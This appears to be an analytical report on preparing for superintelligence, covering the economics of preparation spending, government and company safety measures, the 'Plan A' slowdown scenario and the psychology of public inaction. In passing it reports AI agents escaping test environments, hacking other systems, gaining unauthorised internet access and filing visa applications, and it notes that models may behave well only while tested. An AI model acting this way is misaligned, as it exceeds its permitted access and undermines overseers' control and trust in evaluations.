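At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss 5 years away counts for 78% of its full size (1/1.05⁵), and a loss 30 years away counts for 23% (1/1.05³⁰).

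Suppose an unprepared world would have a 10% chance of losing $100 trillion, somewhat less than it produces in a year, and that preparation would prevent a tenth of the loss. Without discounting, it would be worth spending up to 10% × 10% × $100 trillion, or $1 trillion, on preparation.

| Years until the loss | Share that counts today at 5% | Spending justified today |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | $784 billion |
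| 30 | 23% | $231 billion |
| 50 | 8.7% | $87 billion |

Moving the arrival from 5 years away to 30 cuts the justified spending by about 70%, but the remainder is still more than twice the Commerce Department's estimate for Y2K. Harris therefore overstated slightly when he called the time horizon a total non sequitur, because it affects how much to spend, but he was right that a distant date doesn't justify spending nothing.

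The results depend heavily on the discount rate. At 1%, a loss in 30 years still counts for 74% as much as the same loss today. A rate of 5% is reasonable for money, which people could invest in the meantime, but many philosophers reject it for lives because they think a death in 2056 is as bad as a death today. The $100 trillion is also far too low for human extinction, so someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility would get much larger figures in every row.

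### The case for waiting

A better reason to delay than the discount rate is that people may not yet know what to prepare. Hanson likens the warning about AI to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when nobody could have done much with it, rather than to Russell's asteroid. In his view, people have been warned that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with them at some future time, and that they will know a lot more a decade beforehand. In such cases, he advises building up general resources and waiting. He points out that engineers have almost always waited for fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent particular failures.

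The discounting calculation gives some support to this advice. If the $231 billion earned 5% a year, it would grow to $1 trillion in 30 years, and people could then spend it on a danger they understood. Hanson was also responding to Russell's proposal that the whole field stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives. A change on that scale would be a great waste if future systems turned out to work differently.

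Early work on AI safety has been useful, even though nobody knew what the later systems would look like. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. One success doesn't prove that most early research is useful, but it is evidence against the comparison to 1500.

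Some needs are also clear long before the details are. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, once likened worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that AI research is more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. The settlers will certainly need air, even if other details can wait. For superintelligence, the equivalent needs might be inspectors who understand the technology, laws that let them inspect AI companies, and a tested way to shut a system down.

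Waiting is riskier when such preparations take years. Suppose that they take ten years and are useless until finished. Given that HLMI has not arrived yet, the 2023 ESPAI curve implies about a 23% chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 and a 44% chance by the end of 2046. Preparation that starts now would then have a 77% chance of being ready in time, and preparation that starts in ten years would have a 56% chance. To make up for this, the delayed version would have to prevent over a third more of the loss (77/56 ≈ 1.4), ignoring any savings from spending the money later. What people learn in ten years might well improve a technical safety method by that much, but it seems less likely to do so for a training course for inspectors. Many forecasters have also moved their dates earlier since 2023, which increases the risk of waiting.

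Hanson's advice is also hard to follow, because it depends on people recognising when they are in the last decade before the arrival. On that curve, the same 23% is the chance that the last decade before HLMI has already begun.

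## What governments and companies have prepared

Preparation can take years, so one way to judge it is by the money, staff, legal powers and plans already in place, and by whether anyone has practised the procedures or used them in a real incident. Measures that do not address AI at or beyond human level, such as a ban on biased hiring software, do not count in full.

Ordinary AI regulation is partial preparation for superintelligence, because officials could reuse much of it. A regulator that can demand a company's tests for bomb-making advice can also ask whether the company's models resist being shut down. Inspectors who already know the companies would lose less time in an emergency. But many AI laws apply only once a company puts a model on the market, and automated AI research would probably begin with models that a company uses only internally.

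Renaming an agency is little evidence that a government has prepared for superintelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump told American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests AI models, now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government says the country intends to win a race for super intelligence, which is a plan to build it sooner.

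### Money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, from a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The appropriation was part of the $55 million that Congress gave to AI work at NIST, the centre's parent agency, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million, FedScoop reported in January.

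In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to the task force that became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which now has more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts persuading a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and calls the institute a model for other countries. This work mainly concerns what people might do with AI, but the institute would need the same skills and access to models to examine a system that acted on its own.

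Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI articles published from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. That includes work on making ordinary systems reliable, so the share concerned with human-level AI must be lower. The largest charitable funder of AI safety, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), spent about $46 million on it in 2023, according to an overview by Stephen McAleese. Both figures predate the past year's alarm about AI, and current amounts are probably higher. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience. It did not say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it.

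Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024. In February 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors to expect $175–185 billion of capital spending that year.

| Spending | Amount | Year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million | Fiscal 2026 | All its work, including security tests of foreign models |
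| Open Philanthropy | About $46 million | 2023 | Grants for AI safety |
| Companies worldwide | $252 billion | 2024 | AI investment, including mergers and acquisitions |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion (planned) | 2026 | Mostly servers and data centres, not all for AI |

At its planned rate, Alphabet would spend CAISI's annual budget in about 45 minutes. The comparison is slightly unfair, since inspecting a bridge also costs far less than building one. The table also leaves out what AI companies themselves spend on safety, which is hard to separate from their other research. For example, training a model on people's preferences began partly as safety work and helped make ChatGPT a good product. CAISI's budget is little more than half of what IFP considers the minimum for its existing tasks, which is a better sign of underfunding than the comparison with Alphabet.

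### Powers to inspect, fine and block

The European Union has some of the strongest powers over AI in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models includes loss of human control among the risks companies should assess, so these powers are more relevant to superintelligence than most AI regulation is.

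The EU's AI Act may not cover the most dangerous stage of AI development, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. This year AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption protects such tests. The Commission may soon find out whether it does, as it plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg.

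California's SB 53 applies even to models that a company uses only internally. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of that size. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law's first year, predicts that how California implements the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

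The federal government changed course in June, when an executive order had the National Security Agency decide which models are advanced enough to need a government review before release (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Developers submit their models voluntarily, for up to 30 days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in August but kept it secret.

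The US government has also stopped releases without the companies' consent. In June it used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The United States can therefore block a model quickly, but this falls short as an emergency procedure because the public doesn't know what would trigger it next time, and blocking a release doesn't stop a company from using the model to build the next one.

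In October the White House made AI incident reports mandatory, just after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the order, which came from the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force under the director of national intelligence. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that the task force's announcement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

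China closely regulates AI services, but mostly their content. Since 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, and since 2025 they have had to label AI-generated material. These rules give officials considerable control over companies but don't prepare officials for AI that surpasses human abilities. A non-binding framework from September 2025 does discuss the loss of human control, and earlier that year Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI.

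#### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of them law, that would give the US government clearer power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally.

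The SAFE draft is also the first to address recursive self-improvement directly. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a minimum of human oversight, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could hardly enforce this with a budget of $15 million, so the bill would need to include much more funding.

Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Even if it became law on 1 January 2027, which is not realistic, those measures would not take effect until July 2028. That may well be too late if the AI Futures Project is right, but 18 months is quite fast for anyone who trusts the 2047 date from the survey of published researchers.

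The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is not law either, but it would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* has argued that it would criminalise AI that people already use. Whether or not the magazine is right, any ban needs a definition that separates superintelligence from a very good tool, and the definitions in the surveys would not work well in criminal law.

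### What companies have promised and done

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance what would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without better controls. Each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed that threshold.

Under its framework, OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the highest level of risk, "critical", until it can build better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought OpenAI's models might have crossed that threshold when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved but did not confirm whether the threshold had been crossed, and a threshold is of limited use if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has reached it.

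The break-in led OpenAI to pause parts of its most advanced development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, and it has since cut off live internet access during such training. OpenAI has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

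These pauses are better evidence of preparation than any written promise, because they show that a leading company can stop and then start again. But both followed containment failures, and two weeks is enough time to fix containment but not to solve the underlying problem of alignment, which is making sure that a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

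OpenAI now also requires safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear power stations have long had to provide them. The developer has to show that the model is safe and can't proceed merely because nobody has found a danger. Good evidence is hard to get for a very capable model, because it may recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts.

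Outside evaluators can check some of this. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic could not veto their reports but could make narrow redactions. In November OpenAI agreed to similar work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. This is much more access than outsiders had in 2023, but a redaction can still matter a great deal, as it did in METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

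Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors. Their September accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), had no deadlines. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. In December the companies agreed to name an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

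| Measure | Is it binding? | Has an incident tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge to pause at "critical" risk | No | Yes, but OpenAI did not confirm whether the pledge applied |
| OpenAI's power to halt its own training | No | Yes, in August and September 2026 |
| OpenAI's safety cases | No | No public test yet |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Only by agreement with each company | In part: METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in before OpenAI's agreement |
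| Auditors under the White House accord | No | No |
| Reports to the Super Intelligence Force | Yes, according to the White House, but with no stated penalty | Anthropic's disclosures came before the rule |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Yes, with fines | Investigations may begin this month |

Most of the company measures are voluntary, and a company could withdraw them when they become expensive. Companies don't always want them to become compulsory. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

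### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

Few documents try to describe the whole path from today's AI to a safe superintelligence. One is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Kokotajlo and the other writers want several companies in several countries to advance slowly and in public. The companies would disclose "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), as Kokotajlo puts it in Axios' *First look*, so that outsiders could check their work. Inspectors would audit data centres and chip factories to check compliance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario still allows the world's computing power to grow but holds back improvements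 in algorithms. During the delay, researchers would work on alignment, and governments would have time to deal with job losses and the concentration of power.

Much of the debate concerns whether to limit algorithms or computers. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, the requirement falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, after ten years. Work that once needed a vast data centre could then run in a modest one, so a treaty that limited only the number of chips would gradually stop working.

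A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears something faster, the discovery of a far more efficient method that anyone could copy, and wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as they have with military radar. Defenders of Plan A answer that the plan already slows algorithmic progress considerably, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant objects that if only Washington and Beijing knew the efficient method, each could run it in a data centre hidden from the other.

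Other critics would instead restrict the supply of chips and let research continue. One of them thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. The scenario's writers also outline a longer halt, Plan S, and concede that it might be better than what they recommend.

Semafor reports criticism from the opposite side, by people who want AI to advance faster and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that a delay would also postpone the benefits, and asked what would happen to the plan if AI progressed slowly anyway. The last question deserves more attention than it has received, because a deal designed for an emergency in 2030 could mean giving up a lot if the emergency did not come until 2060.

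The plan acknowledges that the politics are difficult. According to a summary by Hamamoto, it gives a 3–15% chance that the plan will be carried out and a 25–50% chance of an all-out race. Even with those odds, the plan can still be useful because it shows governments what they would need if they changed their minds.

### How much is still missing

Russell's out-of-office reply described 2023 fairly well but is no longer accurate. At the start of that year, no government had an institute for testing advanced AI, the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and no leading company had published a framework with thresholds for stopping. Governments can now fine companies and block models, and at least one company has halted its most important work. Governments have made the most progress on legal powers, but public funding for overseeing AI has grown much less than the technology itself.

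The gap remains large because most of these measures deal with one company or one model at a time, and three tasks need much broader measures.

#### Responding to an emergency

If a model copied itself onto rented computers in several countries and kept working, OpenAI's 35-second stop would not help, because it controls only OpenAI's own machines. NIST has published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and in 2024 the US cybersecurity agency ran exercises in which companies and officials rehearsed AI security incidents. These practices and exercises would be useful in the first hours, but they don't establish who could order data centres abroad to shut down, how anyone would confirm that every copy was gone, or how hospitals would manage if the shutdown disabled AI systems they relied on.

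#### Verifying an agreement

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies told the US government in July that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. One detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the number of calculations used to train a model, track AI chips to check compliance with that limit, and restrict dangerous research.

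Chips are sensible to track because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. But inspectors would also have to find the millions of chips already sold, and nobody has tried this on the scale a treaty would require. Hashim and colleagues report that in December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that had allegedly reached China through the company Megaspeed. If following one customer's purchases is this hard, an agreement between rivals would need much better records. Negotiators could start testing such records on a small scale now, without agreeing on any slowdown.

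#### Supporting displaced workers

In the Plan A scenario, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Unemployment insurance would not solve this problem, because in most states it pays for at most 26 weeks, on the assumption that people will find another job, and it depends on taxes on the wages of those who still have one. The US government's super intelligence website offers AI lessons for schoolchildren and a student competition. These may help children use AI, but they are not a plan for adults who can no longer find paid work.

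A government could plan for job losses from AI without knowing when they would happen. It could decide in advance how much unemployment would have to rise before it extended unemployment benefits, and how to tax the profits of automated companies to fund the extension. If the jobs never disappeared, the plan would have cost very little.

### The view that this is enough, or too much

Some people think current preparation is about right or already excessive. The median expert on the LEAP panel expects AGI in about 2057, and a law written now may not suit the technology that arrives 30 years later. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They prefer measures that make society resilient to many kinds of failure, and warn that restricting who may build AI would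 concentrate power. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks a pause in AI development would let China pull ahead.

These are serious arguments against a slowdown, but much weaker ones against better inspection, which costs far less. If AI would raise world output by 1%, delaying that gain for a year would cost over $1 trillion, ten thousand times what Obernolte thinks CAISI needs.

A $100 million centre that prevented only a thousandth of a possible $100 trillion loss would save $100 billion if the danger is real, so it is worth its budget if the chance of the loss is at least 0.1%. A one-year delay that prevented a tenth of the loss would save $10 trillion, so at a cost of $1 trillion it would be worthwhile only if the chance were at least 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 2% should therefore oppose the delay but still want to give CAISI several times its present budget. The delay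 could also be worthwhile for anyone who thinks extinction is a real possibility.

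## Public opinion, and why worry rarely becomes action

Polls from the United States, home of most of the leading AI companies, show that most Americans have heard warnings that superintelligence is dangerous, and that most say they are worried. This makes it hard to believe that governments have done so little about it because voters are unaware of the warnings.

### What Americans tell pollsters

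In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Taken literally, these answers make the public far more pessimistic than AI researchers, whose median estimates of the chance of extinction or something as bad were 5% or 10% in the 2023 ESPAI survey.

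We probably shouldn't take "somewhat likely" literally, since it has no number attached and people choose it in a few seconds. Karger and colleagues found that the public's numerical estimates of this risk also vary enormously with the wording of the question. The polls are better evidence that people have heard of the danger and don't dismiss it than of how probable they think it is.

Later polls that asked different questions also found widespread worry. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This question is easier to agree with than YouGov's, since someone who puts the chance at 1% can still be very concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI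 models acting on their own to harm people, and want development slowed but not stopped. In October, 64% told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

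AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts, whom it found mainly through AI conference programmes. It reported that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts' jobs depend on AI, so they may be biased in its favour as well as better informed. Pew surveyed both groups in the second half of 2024, before most of the progress that has since shortened forecasts.

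LEAP's public sample suggests that people can fear AI without overestimating how fast it is improving. In the wave of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be able to do software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success. The median member of the public said 2037, seven years later than the median expert. Only 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters. The public's average rating of how important AI will be by 2040, on the Technological Richter Scale, rose by only 0.07 in nine months, about a third of the rise among experts.

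The public doesn't know how soon experts think the most capable systems may arrive. People are already worried, but telling them the expected dates might make them more impatient for action.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such machines.

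Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment research at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and admitted in the same post to having no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that other prominent figures then joined in. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term".

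The warnings got attention. Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026) reports that Coxon's post had 104 million views by the following day. A view is counted each time the post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several. A week later, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, called to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

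An effect on public opinion is much harder to find. The best comparison is from Quinnipiac, which asked the same question before and after the warnings. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September, 53% did. Polls on the pace of AI show a similar result, although different organisations ran them. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults said in February that AI was advancing too quickly, and YouGov (2026) reported 71% in early May. The 64% in October is no higher than one would have expected without any warnings.

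One possible explanation is that most of the people such a warning could persuade were already worried. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who were angry about AI had already risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Another is that the warnings changed how often people think about the danger, which these questions don't measure.

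An earlier warning coincided with a larger change in opinion. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov (2023) then found a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5% had done so. But ChatGPT had come out a few months before the statement, so the statement cannot explain the whole rise.

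Averages can also hide a growing political divide. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This divide may matter more than the overall level of concern, because it is easier to legislate on a danger that worries both parties equally than on one that voters associate with the other side.

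### Distance in time and kind

Knowing about a danger and fearing it are evidently not enough to make people act. Psychologists and economists have several explanations for this, but most of their experiments concern climate change, disasters or disease, and the results may not apply to AI.

People give less weight to harm that is distant in time or unlike anything they know. Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney measured the effect of time in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994). They asked about 3,000 American households to choose between two government programmes of equal cost, such as one saving 100 people from pollution now and one saving 200 people in fifty years. They varied the delay and the number of lives between respondents. For the median respondent, saving one person today was worth as much as saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in a century.

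The first of those figures corresponds to a discount rate of 7.4% a year, higher than the 5% in the earlier calculation of how much to spend on preparation, although it applies to lives rather than money. Some respondents had a better reason than impatience. They expected that society would find another way to save the future people in the meantime, which is much like Hanson's argument for waiting.

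The danger from AI can also seem remote because it is unlike anything people have experienced. This is harder to measure, but it shows in how people talk. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down his local motorway, and that his main concern was the loss of jobs. When he talked about the danger to humanity, he referred to the film *Terminator*. Asked which worried them more, 52% of the Quinnipiac respondents chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

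Discounting falls far short of explaining the inaction. Even at 7.4% a year, a death ten years from now counts for about half as much as a death today. Someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate and halved it would still face a 5% chance of everyone dying, and few people would ignore a 5% chance of being killed by a gas boiler. Distance in time also doesn't explain why people who expect superintelligence in 2027 mostly go on with their lives.

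### No disaster to remember

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A superintelligent machine has never caused a catastrophe, so that danger is harder to believe in than one people can remember.

For *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher tracked flood insurance purchases in communities across the United States for years before and after large floods. Luck largely determines which communities flood in a given year, so the study comes close to a controlled experiment. The number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then drifted back to its old level over roughly a decade, although the risk of flooding was the same as before. Purchases rose about a third as much in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one,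 apparently because people saw the disaster on the news.

If AI follows the same pattern, preparation should come in bursts after incidents and then fade. The record so far is consistent with this. OpenAI paused its training after its models escaped their limits, and the White House made incident reports mandatory after Anthropic's disclosure.

But people have sometimes prepared for things that had never happened. Companies and governments prepared for Y2K, and NASA practised deflecting an asteroid. Memory can also make people doubt warnings. Anyone who remembers the AI promises of the 1960s, or Hinton's forecast about radiologists, knows that AI predictions have failed before.

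### Numbers too large to feel

People's concern does not grow in proportion to the size of a disaster. William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans in the early 1990s what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000, and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Respondents seem to have imagined a single oily bird and chosen an amount based on how they felt about it.

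In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked more than a thousand Americans to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They were also asked which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to extinction. In the basic version, only about 23% chose the step to extinction, even though extinction would prevent every future generation from existing. The share rose to about 77% in a group who had read that humanity would have an extremely good future if it survived.

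That large difference suggests that people don't have a fixed view about extinction, and that many don't think about future generations until someone mentions them. But it does little to explain why people fail to act. Even the deaths of 80% of humanity would justify a great deal of preparation, and people regularly insure themselves against losses as small as a stolen telephone. Insensitivity to scale explains why people don't treat extinction as a million times worse than an ordinary disaster, but not why they would treat it as less urgent.

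### One person's share

"I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know," Theusch said of AI. Feeling helpless can stop people from acting even when they think the danger is real and close.

The same amount of help can seem less worthwhile when the problem is larger. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997). Participants imagined that they were awarding a $10 million grant for medical research and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve it. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. A treatment that saved 10,000 lives a year would therefore have met the median requirement for the smaller disease but fallen far short of it for the larger one.

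There is also a form of helplessness that involves no mistake. Suppose that a campaign by a million people would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and that everyone in it contributes equally. Each person's share is

0.01 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

Joining lowers each person's risk of death by about one in 100 million, so someone who values their own survival at $10 million gains ten cents' worth of safety. For someone who counts every life equally, the same reduction is worth about 80 lives, because it applies to more than eight billion people. A person can therefore be sincerely frightened of superintelligence and still be right, from a purely selfish point of view, not to join. Countries avoid this problem with flood barriers by paying for them out of taxes.

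People may also think, quite reasonably, that this is what they have a government for. Nervous airline passengers don't inspect the engines themselves.

However, a single vote is also very unlikely to change the result, and well over a hundred million Americans vote in presidential elections. A few people have also done much more about AI than their small chance of changing the outcome would justify. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes members of the protest group Stop AI who were arrested for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. And helplessness is a poor excuse for ministers and the heads of AI companies, who have far more than a one-in-a-million influence on the outcome. They are waiting more because of one another than because they are helpless.

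### Other people's calm

When people are unsure whether something is an emergency, they look at how others are behaving. If everyone does this at once while hiding their own alarm, the whole group can conclude that nothing is wrong.

Bibb Latané and John Darley demonstrated this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came through a vent. Of the 24 who were alone, 18 reported it within six minutes. In another version, each student shared the room with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing. Only one student in ten reported it. The others stayed as the room filled with smoke, and many later said they had thought it was steam or something from the air conditioning. The groups were small, but the difference between 75% and 10% is too large to be explained by chance.

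People underestimate how willing others are to act on climate change. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of people in their own country were willing. People who think they are in the minority have less reason to speak up, and their silence then misleads others.

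Wennerberg suspects that the calm of AI safety researchers has a similar effect. Hubinger wrote about possible human extinction in a cheerful post with an exclamation mark, and others bury the possibility in paragraphs of qualifications. A reader who would be terrified by a 10% chance of extinction may well conclude that the researchers don't mean it.

This explanation has become weaker in the past few months, because polls showing that most Americans share the worry have been in the news since September. It is also less clear how to act on the worry than it was for a student in the smoky room, who needed only to open a door and tell someone. The authorities have already heard about superintelligence, so it isn't obvious whom to tell.

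### Distrust of the messengers

The people who know most about advanced AI generally work, or used to work, for the companies that build it. Their warnings can look like advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Paris Marx, a technology industry critic quoted by Wennerberg, calls talk of an AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that promotes the companies and distracts from more ordinary harms. Warnings are also less convincing when the people giving them keep doing what they warn about.

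In 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested this second point on climate change. Participants read advice about saving energy from a researcher with either a large or a small carbon footprint. They found the researcher with the large footprint much less credible and were less inclined to follow the same advice.

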